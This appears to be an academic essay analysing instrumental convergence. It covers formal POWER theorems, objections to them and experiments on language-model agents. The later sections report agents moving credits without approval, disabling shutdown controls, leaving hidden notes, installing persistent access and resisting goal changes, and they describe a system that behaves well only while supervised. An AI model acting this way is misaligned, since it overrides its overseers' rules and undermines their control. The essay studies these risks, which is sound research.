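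In one of her examples, someone offers Anton a new laptop if his present one is at least five years old. It is four years old, but he could lie. If Anton considers only the effects on the world, he weighs what he would gain and lose by lying. An embedded Anton also considers that lying today may make him more likely to lie later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the laptop is worth 10 to him, a later lie would be a loss of 100 by his present standards, and lying now raises the probability of that later lie by 0.2. The expected loss is 20, which is more than the laptop is worth to him, so he tells the truth.

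Ammann then imagines an agent that wants global peace. The usual worry is that it would first seize enough power to dominate the world, then impose peace. But if violence would make the agent's future self more violent and less devoted to peace, this plan defeats itself, and the agent may prefer what she calls "pursuing peace peacefully". She suggests that this might even be convergent.

She adds other reasons an instrumental reasoner may care about what kind of means it uses. Agents with limited computing power can do better by following rules than by calculating every consequence. Being trustworthy is often the easiest way to appear trustworthy. And under functional decision theory, an agent should choose the decision procedure it wants to have in every problem with the same structure. This also matters to Emmy if there are copies of her.

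Ammann proposes this without proving a theorem, and calls it largely an open question what embedded reasoners would converge on. Part of the argument doesn't need a new kind of rationality. An ordinary expected utility maximiser who knows that lying will change its later behaviour can include that in its decision tree, much as Gallow's Sia predicts what she would do with different desires. Ammann adds the premise that acting in a certain way makes the agent more inclined to act that way again. This is plausible for people, but a system that doesn't learn from its own actions won't become more violent by using violence.

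Her example also has an unusual goal, because peace partly consists in how the agent itself behaves. An agent that wants to build a monument can use violence and lose nothing, as long as its future self still wants the monument. For most goals, the argument supports only avoiding means that would make the agent's future self pursue something else. That is close to preserving one's final goals, which is already on Bostrom's list, and it excludes different means for different agents. The peace-lover has reason to avoid violence, while a would-be conqueror has reason to avoid acts of mercy that might soften him.

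Turning this into a theorem would require specifying how actions change the agent and which later part of the world counts as its future self. Garrabrant and colleagues can write one table for an agent before it makes a commitment and another for the agent afterwards, but someone must first decide that both tables describe the same agent.

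## Whether a definition can avoid choosing a measure, a description and a baseline

Suppose we have settled where the agent ends and which later choices belong to it. To call "go right" convergent in the left/right example, we still have to decide which outcomes to list, how to weight the goals an agent might have, and what to compare going right with. The accounts in the earlier sections disagree about whether facts about the world determine any of these decisions or the modeller has to make them all.

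### Three corners of a dead end

Suppose an agent in the dead end *a* can stand in any of three corners, and count these as three outcomes with independent utilities. There are now three outcomes on the left and two on the right, so going right is better with probability 2/5 instead of 2/3. The floor plan is the same, but "go left" is now the convergent choice. The dead end also now has more POWER than the junction. With uniform rewards, a patient agent can expect 3/4 at the dead end, from the best of three draws, and 2/3 at the junction, from the best of two.

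This happens only because the agent can choose its corner. If a draught instead blows it into one at random, going left leads to three equally likely outcomes. With uniformly distributed utilities, going right is then better with probability 13/18, or about 72%, because averaging over the corners makes a very good result on the left less likely. Listing more outcomes therefore helps one side only if the agent can choose among them.

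Describing everything as finely as possible, so that nothing remains to be split, gives a worse result. In a small version of an example of Turner's, an agent watches a screen with four black-and-white pixels and flips one of them at each of three steps. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", meaning that it can still press buttons but the screen no longer responds. If it starts with the second pixel, it keeps control. The table compares these two opening moves, with an independent utility for each item the agent might care about.

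| What the agent's goals concern | Items available after dying | Items available after surviving | Probability that surviving is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last image, and whether the agent is alive | 1 | 7 | 7/8 |
| The whole sequence of images | 1 | 16 | 16/17 |
| The sequence of images and button presses | 16 | 16 | 1/2 |

In the last row, a dead agent can still produce sixteen different records, because the records include its button presses even when they do nothing. The tree of records has the same number of branches at every step, so each first move is equally likely to lead to the agent's favourite record, and no move is instrumentally convergent. Turner concludes that optimal behaviour for random goals of this kind would look like random twitching.

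The result requires equal branching, but in chess the number of legal moves varies. A commenter on Turner's work described an experiment in which a chess program gave every position an arbitrary value. The program still played better the further ahead it searched, because it tended to choose moves that led to positions where its pieces had more moves.

Adding button presses to the record does not remove convergence by itself either. An agent that cares only about the last image still has a 7/8 chance of preferring to survive, whatever else the record contains, because its utility function gives the same value to all records that end with the same image. Convergence disappears when we drop that assumption and draw a separate utility for each record, so a finer description removes convergence through the measure we put on it.

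### The chatbot and the action log

Turner and a critic argued about what this means for POWER. The critic's example was a sales chatbot whose state is all the text that it and the customer have written so far. If that text includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window, the chatbot can never lose options, and with independent rewards for each state, POWER is the same in every state.

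Suppose the chatbot's first message either keeps the customer or drives them away, and the chatbot can then send any of ten second messages. If the state records messages that nobody reads, ten transcripts are possible after either first message, and the two first messages are equally likely to be best. If recording stops when the customer leaves, ten transcripts are possible after keeping the customer but only one after driving them away, so keeping the customer is better with probability 10/11.

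Turner accepted that POWER would be constant and said that the chatbot would then have no convergent goals. The critic objected that a sufficiently capable chatbot might hack the customer's computer, seize resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner replied that the critic had moved from a model of a conversation to a model of the whole world. In the conversation model, nothing can stop the chatbot from producing text, so it has nothing to protect. The critic answered that he had in mind a particular reward, the money the customer pays, and a state that covers every atom in an Earth-like world.

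By that stage Turner and the critic were discussing different claims. A chatbot that wants money may well have reason to seize a computer, even if most goals definable over transcripts give it no such reason. Turner is right that the example doesn't establish *convergence*. But the critic's observation applies far beyond chatbots. If the state of any environment includes a log of the agent's past actions, and the same number of actions is available everywhere, the states form an equally branching tree and POWER is constant. It seems odd that a small record that influences nothing could make the convergence thesis inapplicable.

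Turner replied that such a log is not an ordinary part of the world, because it would have to keep recording the agent's choices even after the agent was destroyed. The critic suggested a security camera in the room, and Turner pointed out that a camera has nothing to film once the agent is dead. The critic then observed that physical laws could preserve the same information. If the laws are deterministic and reversible, and different actions have different effects, the present state of the world already determines every past action. Turner has said that such a world, if fully observed, is much like the case with button presses. He adds that convergence may persist even if the agent can't observe everything, provided its goals concern what it does observe.

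That reply makes the answer depend on how someone built the agent. Turner defends this because the choice of states and actions determines which reward functions anyone can give the system, and he thinks a theory should reflect that. His defence is reasonable for a system whose designers wrote down a list of states, but we have no such list to consult for an agent we know nothing about.

### Four ways of weighting goals

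The simplest measure is a fixed probability distribution, such as one that draws each utility independently from a uniform distribution. It gives an exact figure for any pair of positions, but anyone who doubts the distribution can reject the figure.

The orbit theorems require less, since they only count the rearrangements of a goal's utilities. Turner and colleagues compare this to giving each rearrangement one equal vote. Designers who try to specify good reward functions might favor some rearrangements over others, but Turner and colleagues suspect that rearrangements without bad incentives may be hard to specify.

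Most goals can favour the position with more options in each pair, even when most disagree with the resulting ranking of all the positions. Turner and colleagues warn that their results compare positions two at a time. Suppose three positions offer one, two and three outcomes, all different. Then 2/3 of goals favour the second position over the first, and 3/5 favour the third over the second, but only 1/3 rank the third above the second and the second above the first.

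Tarsney considers all symmetric distributions that meet his other conditions. This is closely related to counting rearrangements, because a symmetric distribution gives every rearrangement of a goal the same probability. If at least as many rearrangements favor going right as going left in every orbit, then going right is at least as likely as going left under every symmetric distribution.

Tarsney justifies symmetry by our ignorance of the agent's goals, but that ignorance doesn't determine what to count as one outcome. The choice matters even if we allow every symmetric distribution. Suppose a distribution is symmetric over the five outcomes $a_1, a_2, a_3, b$ and $c$. An agent at the dead end takes its favourite corner, so the dead end is worth $\max\{u(a_1),u(a_2),u(a_3)\}$ to it. The average of this maximum is at least the average of $u(a_1)$, which by symmetry equals the average of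 $u(b)$. If the distribution is also symmetric over the dead end, *b* and *c*, these averages must all be equal. That is possible only if the three corners always have the same utility, and by symmetry *b* and *c* must then have that utility too. The agent would therefore always be indifferent among all five outcomes. Tarsney excludes such agents, so no distribution is permitted under both the five-outcome and the three-outcome description.

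The fourth measure gives more weight to goals with short descriptions. It has some appeal here, because a goal that distinguishes the corners of a dead end usually takes longer to state than one that ignores them. One commenter suggested that the orbit results would survive the change, since describing a rearranged goal takes only a little longer than describing the original. Other commenters found a mistake in this. Suppose a goal that favours dying takes 100 bits to write down, and 1,024 rearrangements of it favour surviving. Picking out one of them takes 10 more bits, and stating the rule for rearranging takes another $c$ bits. Together these descriptions weigh

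$$1024 \times 2^{-(110+c)} = 2^{-(100+c)},$$

which is no more than the weight of the original goal. The number $c$ may be large, because the rule may have to describe the environment. The commenter withdrew the claim. Simple goals may still favour survival, since some of the rearranged goals may have shorter descriptions of their own, but the theorems don't establish it.

Turner and his critic also disagreed about simplicity. The critic expected few simple goals to concern an action log, because an arbitrary rule for rewarding sequences of $n$ binary choices takes about $2^n$ bits to state. Turner noted that some of these goals can be stated very briefly, such as "make the log begin with these actions". He still expects convergence in practice, because the goals that people would want to give a system have a lot of structure.

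| Weights on goals | What they presuppose | Right is better, one dead-end outcome | Right is better, three corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | The distribution | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| All rearrangements of distinct utilities | Equal counting | 4 of 6 | 48 of 120 |
| Every symmetric distribution, ignoring ties | No listed outcome is special | 2/3 | 2/5 |
| Short descriptions count for more | A language | Depends on the language | Depends on the language |

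The first three measures treat the listed outcomes alike, so their results change when the list changes. The simplicity measure distinguishes between outcomes, but it requires choosing a language, which was already a problem for random plans.

### Promoting a goal, compared with what?

Bostrom says that attaining a convergent value would increase the chances of realising the agent's goal, but he doesn't say what the increase is relative to. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the thesis therefore depends on what it means for an action to promote a goal.

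Philosophers have proposed several baselines. One is the chance of success if the agent does nothing. On this account, doing nothing could never promote success, even when it is the best way to succeed, because it can't raise the chance of success above the baseline it sets. Another baseline is the chance of success if the agent doesn't perform the action in question. Suppose an email to either the head of a department or the dean would guarantee an applicant a job, and the applicant will write to one if not to the other. Writing to the head then doesn't promote getting the job, even though it guarantees it, because the applicant would get the job anyway.

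A third proposal compares the chance of success just after the action with the chance just before it. In Sharadin's counterexample, Artie wants tenure and may publish regularly, sporadically or never.

| Plan | Probability that Artie adopts it | Probability of tenure if he does |
|---|---|---|
| Regular publication | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Sporadic publication | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| No publication | 0.02 | 0.001 |

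Before he chooses, his chance of tenure is

$$0.88\times0.95 + 0.10\times0.75 + 0.02\times0.001 \approx 0.911.$$

If he then publishes sporadically, his chance falls to 0.75. The third proposal therefore counts sporadic publishing as working against his goal, which is absurd given that he could have published nothing.

Sharadin prefers to say that an action promotes a goal compared with some other action. Publishing sporadically promotes tenure compared with never publishing, since the probability of tenure is 0.75 instead of 0.001, but not compared with publishing regularly. On this view, there is no further question of whether publishing sporadically promotes tenure in itself.

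The same holds for convergence. The claim that going right is convergent is incomplete until we say what the alternative is. We can add a third corridor to the left/right example, straight ahead, which leads to a junction with four outcomes of its own. Going right still beats going left with probability 2/3, but it beats going straight on with probability only 1/3, and it is the best of the three moves with probability 2/7.

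Sharadin uses this dependence on a baseline to attack the inference from convergence to danger. Nearly any goal would be a reason to seek extreme amounts of resources rather than none. But this reason will lead to dangerous behaviour only in agents whose sole alternative is to have nothing, and he notes that a guaranteed basic income would remove that reason. The more worrying claim is that seeking extreme rather than moderate amounts would promote nearly any goal, and he thinks this is false. A million dollars is no more useful than one dollar to someone who wants to buy a stick of gum, and it would hinder someone who wants to be middle-class.

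Bostrom's examples are mostly goals without a natural limit, such as calculating more digits of $\pi$. For these, Sharadin separates having resources from trying to get them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 10% chance of reaching its target without resources, 80% with a moderate amount and 95% with an extreme amount. An attempt to get the extreme amount succeeds half the time, and a failed attempt leaves the agent with a 40% chance. The attempt is then worth

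$$0.5\times0.95 + 0.5\times0.40 = 0.675.$$

Seeking extreme resources promotes the goal compared with having none, but not compared with settling for a moderate amount, even though *having* an extreme amount would be best.

Sharadin also considers an account on which an action promotes a goal if it brings the world closer to what the goal describes. On that view, acquiring resources doesn't generally promote a goal. If the goal is to count the sand on a beach, for example, a world with a rich observer is no closer to one where the sand has been counted than a world with a poor observer. This account seems to miss what makes something a means, and its defenders usually combine it with a probabilistic account.

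The contrastive account should not be a problem for the formal definitions, because they already compare one action, state or option set with another. It also weakens Bostrom's argument less than Sharadin suggests. A maximiser chooses the best of all its options, so extreme resources are dangerous if, for enough goals, seeking them is better than anything else the agent could do. The gum example may also be weaker than it seems, since a rich buyer could guard against the shop being shut, and on a probabilistic account any increase in probability counts, however small. Sharadin is right that nobody has shown for what share of goals extreme resources are better than moderate ones, but defining that share again requires a measure.

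### What survives every controllable splitting

Perhaps a definition could avoid choosing a description by accepting only comparisons that hold under every description. The following argument about which comparisons would remain doesn't come from any of the authors above, but it uses the separating line from Tarsney's proof about Inclusion.

Let $A$ and $B$ be two option sets over the same finite list of outcomes. A *controllable splitting* replaces an outcome $o$ with versions $o_1,\dots,o_k$, and an agent that reaches $o$ by any route can choose the version. A lottery that gave $o$ a probability of 0.3 becomes the set of all lotteries that divide that 0.3 among the versions.

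If $A$ contains $B$, this remains true after any controllable splitting, because the splitting does the same thing to a lottery in either set. Therefore

$$\max_{l\in A} u(l) \;\ge\; \max_{l\in B} u(l)$$

for every utility function $u$ on the new outcomes. No measure over goals is necessary, and no finer list of this kind can overturn the result.

Now suppose that $A$ doesn't contain $B$, and consider first an agent that can only choose among sure outcomes. Some outcome $o$ is then available in $B$ but not in $A$. Let there be $r$ other outcomes in the two sets together. Split $o$ into $k$ versions and draw all utilities independently from one continuous distribution. The best outcome overall is a version of $o$ with probability

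$$\frac{k}{k+r},$$

and in all those cases the agent prefers $B$. So $B$ wins more than half the time once $k$ exceeds $r$. In the left/right example $r$ is 2, which is why three corners were enough.

Chance makes the second half harder, because $A$ may give some probability to every outcome in $B$. One can still prove it for independent normal utilities, but it may require splitting several outcomes. Since $A$ is closed and convex and $B$ contains a lottery outside it, some utility function $v$ values that lottery more highly than everything in $A$. Splitting can imitate $v$. The best of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution is very likely to be close to $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ when $k$ is large. So pick a large number $t$ and split each outcome $o$ into about

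$$k_o = e^{(t+v(o))^2/2}$$

versions. An agent that can choose its favourite version then values $o$ at roughly $t+v(o)$. The constant $t$ adds the same amount to every lottery, so the agent ranks lotteries almost as $v$ does. As $t$ grows, the probability that it prefers $B$ approaches 1.

Inclusion is therefore the only comparison that a controllable splitting can never reverse. Interiority, a special case of inclusion, can't be reversed either. Permuted Inclusion can be, since it ranks the right-hand side higher with one outcome at the dead end and the left-hand side higher with three corners. Tarsney found that some option sets can't be ranked even when the outcomes are fixed. When the description can vary, option sets usually can't be ranked, because inclusion rarely applies. The ordering of Cartesian frames, which also doesn't rely on goals, leaves some pairs unranked too.

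Inclusion still requires that the agent rank lotteries in a fixed way, that its boundary not change, and that different actions can lead to the same outcome. The last requirement fails if goals can concern the route, as in Gallow's grand world decisions. A splitting that records the route isn't controllable in the sense above, since an agent that has gone left can't choose the version in which it went right. If we also allowed those splittings, even inclusion would fail.

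The best reply is that we need not take every splitting seriously. Imitating $v$ can require an absurd number of versions. Raising an outcome's value from about ten standard deviations to about eleven, for example, means increasing the number of versions from about $10^{21}$ to about $10^{26}$. Even treating three corners as separate outcomes may be unjustified if no plausible agent cares which corner it stands in. Natural latents suggest that the structure of the world may make some descriptions better than others, because agents who observe the same things will sometimes have to summarise them by the same variables. Only splittings along such variables would then count, and going right would keep its advantage unless the corners made a difference to something that lasts or spreads.

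The reply makes many splittings look artificial, but it needs the premise that the agents in question have goals about the variables in the favoured description. Someone may care very much about a detail that leaves no trace elsewhere. The corners could also matter in an ordinary way, for instance if each held a different tool. Anyone who relies on the favoured description has to argue for the premise as an empirical claim about those agents, because neither the theorem about natural latents nor the symmetry of a distribution establishes it.

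## What a general result predicts about a particular system

Even a definition of instrumental convergence that held in every position might predict very little about any one system. Most people work for money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad therefore adds a third claim to Goal Realization (certain values would be useful) and Goal Pursuit (agents would pursue them). The third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many agents would likely pursue these values so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

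A few symbols make the gaps easier to see. Suppose more power would improve an agent's prospects by $G$, an attempt to get it succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempt costs the agent $C$ by its own standards, including any harm to others that it minds. Power is useful to the agent if $G>0$. The agent pursues it if

$$pG > C,$$

and pursues it to a catastrophic degree only if this still holds when $C$ includes whatever the agent loses by disempowering humanity. The single utility function in formal accounts covers both $G$ and $C$, but the theorems compare them only across a whole population of possible goals. *The Veto Variable*, which argues that nearly every settled goal gives an agent a reason to weaken human override, concedes that a direction without a magnitude amounts to an incentive and not a prediction.

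### From misalignment to catastrophe

A common informal defence of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit assumes that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents would probably pursue some values far enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad replies that the first assumption is plausible only for mild misalignment. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned but harmless. The second assumption requires agents that give far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or whose other goals can become valuable enough to outweigh it.

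Thorstad accepts that smaller failures happen. One agent, rewarded for keeping the number of visibly dry tomato plants low, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He doubts that such failures will become catastrophic, because a system that understands morality is less likely to take a badly specified goal literally. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

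The exchange is evidence that GPT-4o could recognise the right answer. But an agent can recognise the right answer and still act on another goal, so how systems behave when they have tools and something to gain is better evidence. It also matters whether the goal has an upper limit. If it has none, as with computing digits of $\pi$, and the agent's aversion to disempowering people is a fixed penalty, then enough power will make $pG$ exceed that penalty. If the goal is bounded, $pG$ may never exceed it. Thorstad is right to ask for an argument about degree, and no single argument is likely to cover both kinds of goal.

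### Thorstad's objections to the symmetry theorem

Among formal arguments, Thorstad concentrates on Turner and colleagues' theorem that most rearrangements of a reward function favour keeping options open. He uses one of their environments, in which an agent can enter the left room, enter the right room, or shut down for good.

Thorstad calls one objection *premise shifting*. The theorem supports the claim that agents will resist shutdown, which explains why people couldn't easily stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the system would try. To fill this gap, Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad finds little support for this conjecture. He cites Gallow's point that removing humans might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. He also notes that "power"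 here means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which might include benefiting humanity or saving the whales.

This is a fair account of what the theorem leaves out, and Turner and colleagues claimed less than the argument for catastrophe requires. They wrote that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and that they didn't yet formally understand whether power-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents. They did extrapolate to real systems, though, suggesting that agents of the kind they studied would generally stop their designers from deactivating them if they physically could. That suggestion partly answers Thorstad, since preventing people from using an off switch already takes some power away from them. How much more power an agent would take depends on what it would have to give up to use each method. *The Veto Variable* considers removing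 the people who hold the override, influencing them, becoming indispensable to them, and complying, but doesn't establish which of these would require the agent to give up the least.

Thorstad also argues that designers could easily remove the threat the theorem identifies by replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state might be a different way of counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If defenders of the theorem accept this, there is an easy way to make agents harmless. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, Thorstad argues that they have given up the counting of states that made shutdown look unattractive.

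Suppose the two rooms contain four places where the agent could settle and Dreamland contains twelve. If each place has an independent utility, a patient agent enters Dreamland with probability 12/16, or 3/4. If the agent treats all of Dreamland as one outcome, the probability falls to 1/5. As with the three corners, the probability depends on how outcomes are divided, but here a designer splits the outcome on purpose.

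The more promising reply is that an agent would see through Dreamland. Its defenders can keep counting, provided they count only differences that the agents care about, and they can argue that most goals worth giving a system concern the world outside. The conclusion then depends on an empirical claim about goals, as Thorstad wants. Another reply doesn't require counting differences. An agent outside Dreamland could presumably count sheep too. If it cares about counting sheep but not about where it does so, staying outside offers everything Dreamland offers and more, however many kinds of sheep the designers add. Dreamland would then be strictly better only for agents that value being there.

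Thorstad's deepest objection is that facts about rearranged goals don't influence any agent's behaviour. An agent that values shutdown at 3, two places in the left-hand room at 2 each and two places in the right-hand room at 1 each will shut down. Swapping the values of shutdown and a place on the right would produce an agent that goes right, but the original agent still shuts down because it maximises its own values.

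The theorem would still be informative if the agent could easily have ended up with the swapped values, but Thorstad denies that the theorem implies this. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and it isn't just luck that these values aren't reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more rearrangements of his values that favour crime, but hardly makes him more likely to have become a criminal.

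One can answer that the rearrangements represent an observer's ignorance, not how the agent acquired its goals. Tarsney reads his symmetric distributions this way. That answer works when the observer knows nothing about the system, but people who train a system know a good deal about it. For trained systems, a better answer would identify some values that training does not determine.

### Goals compatible with training

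Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, divide the states of a Markov decision process into those the agent visits during training and those it doesn't. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the trained agent acts optimally in the training states. In CoinRun, the set includes both a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level.

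Suppose the agent now enters a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to further states it never saw in training. Changing the rewards of these unseen states doesn't affect how well a goal fits the training, so a goal in the set stays in the set when those rewards are rearranged.

Some of the new states are *recurrent*, which means that the agent has a policy that returns to them with certainty. If the agent heads for such a state and keeps returning to it, the expected number of visits, discounted for delay, is

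$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t-1}\,\mathbf{1}(s_t = s_{\text{rec}})\right].$$

The agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, so shutdown can be optimal only if its reward is at least $V$ times the reward of the recurrent state. Suppose the discount rate is 0.9 and the agent can enter the recurrent state at the next step and stay there, so that $V=10$. If a goal assigns a reward of 20 to shutdown and 1 to the recurrent state, shutdown yields a return of 20 and staying on yields 10. Swapping the two rewards gives a return of 1 for shutdown and 200 for staying on. With $n$ recurrent states for which $V$ exceeds 1, there are $n$ such swaps for every goal that favours shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90% if there are nine such states.

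They list six assumptions:

- the agent learns a goal during training;
- training picks that goal at random from the training-compatible set;
- there are finitely many states and actions;
- no state has a negative reward;
- the discount rate is high;
- the agent can't get back to any training state from the new one.

The ban on negative rewards excludes agents that lose reward with every further step and might shut down to avoid the loss. But the result depends mostly on the random choice of a goal, which plays the same part as the selection function in Turner's argument about plans. Suppose that people often switched the system off during training, and it learned to value being off. In the theorem, the off state in the new situation is an unseen state with its own reward, so what the system learned doesn't carry over. Krakovna and Kramar first describe a goal as a set of representations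 of favoured and disfavoured *features* of states, then simplify this to a reward for each state. If the old and new off states share a feature that the agent values, one can't swap their rewards freely, and Thorstad's objection applies again.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) proposes a less random way in which the usefulness of power could lead a system to seek it. A system that already had a broad misaligned goal would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Training would reward the good behaviour and so reinforce the goal behind it, and the system would seek power more openly once it detected that training was over. This mechanism would favour dangerous goals over others that fit the training equally well. But it presupposes a system that has such a goal and understands its own situation, which is part of what Goal Pursuit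 was supposed to establish.

### Two agents in one maze

In these theorems, people are at most part of the environment. *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (Harris and Suo, 2022) adds a second agent and measures how one agent's power relates to the other's. Agent H stands for a human and Agent A for a powerful AI that learns much faster. Harris and Suo draw a reward function for each. H learns its best policy in a fixed environment, and A then learns its best policy against H's frozen policy. They average over many pairs of reward functions to get each agent's POWER in every joint arrangement of the two.

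Harris and Suo's maze is a 7×7 grid with 31 open cells, so the two agents, H and A, can stand in 961 joint arrangements. Their goals are unrelated, meaning that one agent's rewards carry no information about the other's. Harris and Suo calculated how H's POWER correlates with A's across all arrangements, then repeated the experiment with a rule that the agents can't occupy the same cell.

| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
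|---|---|---|
| Short ($\gamma=0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long ($\gamma=0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so arrangements that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other, even though their goals weren't designed to conflict. The effect of the rule depends on how far ahead the agents plan. With a short horizon, both agents lose POWER when they stand next to each other and get in each other's way, so both benefit from staying apart. With a long horizon, A has the most POWER when it is close enough to trap H in a dead-end corridor. Harris and Suo were surprised that signs of this blocking strategy appeared rather abruptly, somewhere above a discount rate of 0.9.

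The agents in the first column conflict even though they can share a cell and so can't obstruct each other. They conflict because rewards attach to joint arrangements, so H's goal can concern where A stands. If each agent's rewards depended only on its own position, H's POWER would depend only on H's cell and A's only on A's cell, and the correlation over all 961 arrangements would be exactly zero. The conflict in that column comes from how outcomes are described, whereas the blocked corridor involves physical interference.

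These experiments support a general claim about the correlation's sign better than one about its size, because only the sign was the same across the four settings. An earlier 3×3 grid also gave that sign. But two layouts are a small sample, and H is at a disadvantage because it never adapts to A. Because POWER is an average over goals, the correlations alone don't show how often either agent would choose to trap the other.

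### What language-model agents do

Researchers can observe the behaviour of current AI systems directly. In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko gave language-model agents seven office-style tasks in a computer terminal. Each task has an official route and a shortcut that might help the agent finish. Four of the tasks were as follows.

| Task | Official route | Shortcut |
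|---|---|---|
| Keep cloud services running despite a budget shortfall | Scale the services or request an extension | Move another team's credits without approval |
| Submit a training job before a deadline | Use the assigned account and request more quota | Submit it under a more privileged account |
| Save a training run that cost controls are about to end | Export the model's weights or request an extension | Disable or change the shutdown controls |
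| Resolve support tickets and keep continuity between shifts | Use the approved handoff queue | Leave hidden notes for future sessions |

Ten models tried every task three times in each of eight variants, for a total of 1,680 runs. Most variants forbade the shortcut. Others permitted it, made the rules vague, raised the stakes or blocked the official route. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those runs, and three tasks accounted for 85%.

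Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, or 33 more cases in 210 runs. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. The published totals imply that agents took the shortcut in at most 59 of the 210 blocked runs, or 28%. The shortcut was the only way to complete the task in the blocked runs, so it was certainly useful for the assigned goal, but the agents usually didn't take it. Some may have failed to find it, and others may have put the rules above the task, as Thorstad does with the bank. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't claim to know why agents took the shortcut when they did, and apply the label "instrumental convergence behaviour" only to the type of action.

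In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven models a wider choice of actions. The models worked as system administrators on an isolated Linux machine and could run any shell command. They did ten tasks in a row, with up to 25 turns for each. In one task, a model had to configure remote logins, and installing its own key to keep permanent access would count as seeking power. Some conditions included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. Across 2,800 tasks, language-model judges looked for actions beyond what each task required. After using human annotations to correct the judges' errors, Azarm and colleagues estimated power-seeking rates between 0 and about 5%, depending on the model. When they explicitly prompted models to seek power, the judges detected it every time.

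The low rates depend partly on which behaviors are counted. Azarm and colleagues define power-seeking as going beyond what the task requires, so a model that takes dangerous but necessary access scores zero. They also found that resistance to changes in the model's goals was more pronounced than power-seeking, but they classify it separately, whereas Bostrom lists keeping one's goals intact among the convergent instrumental values.

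In other recent tests, the agent answers in words, so it can only describe seizing resources. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), the agent responds to requests, such as one to organise a climate conference, and a second model scores each response between 0 and 1 for signs of instrumental convergence.

A rate of 5% therefore describes particular models in particular situations. If Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had left out the blocked variant, the remaining 1,470 runs would have contained at most 53 cases, or 3.6%. If they had used only that variant, the rate would have been at least 15.7%. Neither figure would contradict a theorem about most goals, because nobody drew the models' goals from the theorem's distribution.

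### A ranking fixed in advance

Observed behaviour can show whether a general ranking of positions helps predict what real systems do, though it can't refute a theorem like Tarsney's. An environment-specific account allows a separate calculation for each environment. A general account gains support if one ranking, fixed before the results are known, predicts choices in new environments about as well as rankings fitted to each environment.

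Before running such a test, experimenters would have to write down where the agent ends, which outcomes they will distinguish, and which pairs of positions the ranking doesn't compare. Otherwise they could explain almost any choice afterwards by splitting one outcome into several. They would also give each system many different goals, since a preference that appears under only one goal isn't convergence.

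The environments should offer different actions, such as shell commands in one, board game moves in another and emails in a third. In some, the choice that looks more powerful should not be the one that leaves more options. For example, being switched off might move a program to a machine where it can do more, or a privileged account might lock its user out after an hour. A rule such as "avoid shutdown" or "get the better account" would then fail where ranking choices by the options they leave succeeds. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues include a related control, a permitted shortcut that doesn't help with the task. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another useful method, checking whether a model makes consistent decisions when it takes conflicting roles.

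If the fixed ranking predicted nearly as well as the local ones, there would be little reason to treat convergence as relative to an environment. If only the local rankings predicted well, successful prediction would depend on the details of each environment. If neither did, the systems might be following habits, or their particular goals might matter more than what most goals have in common. The experimenters would also have to report how many pairs the ranking covers, because a ranking that is always right but applies to only one pair in fifty has little practical use.

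None of the studies cited here includes this test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found cases concentrated in three of their seven tasks, which counts slightly against a general ranking. But they didn't order the shortcuts by how many options each would open up, so we can't tell whether the shortcuts in those three tasks would have opened up the most.

Tarsney expects general results to predict best when an agent is offered near-absolute power, and a sandbox is an easy way to make that offer. Full control of an isolated machine is nearly absolute power for an agent that cares only about what happens on the machine, but it may be worth very little to an agent that cares about what its evaluators will do next. Even this test therefore needs some evidence about what the system's goals concern.
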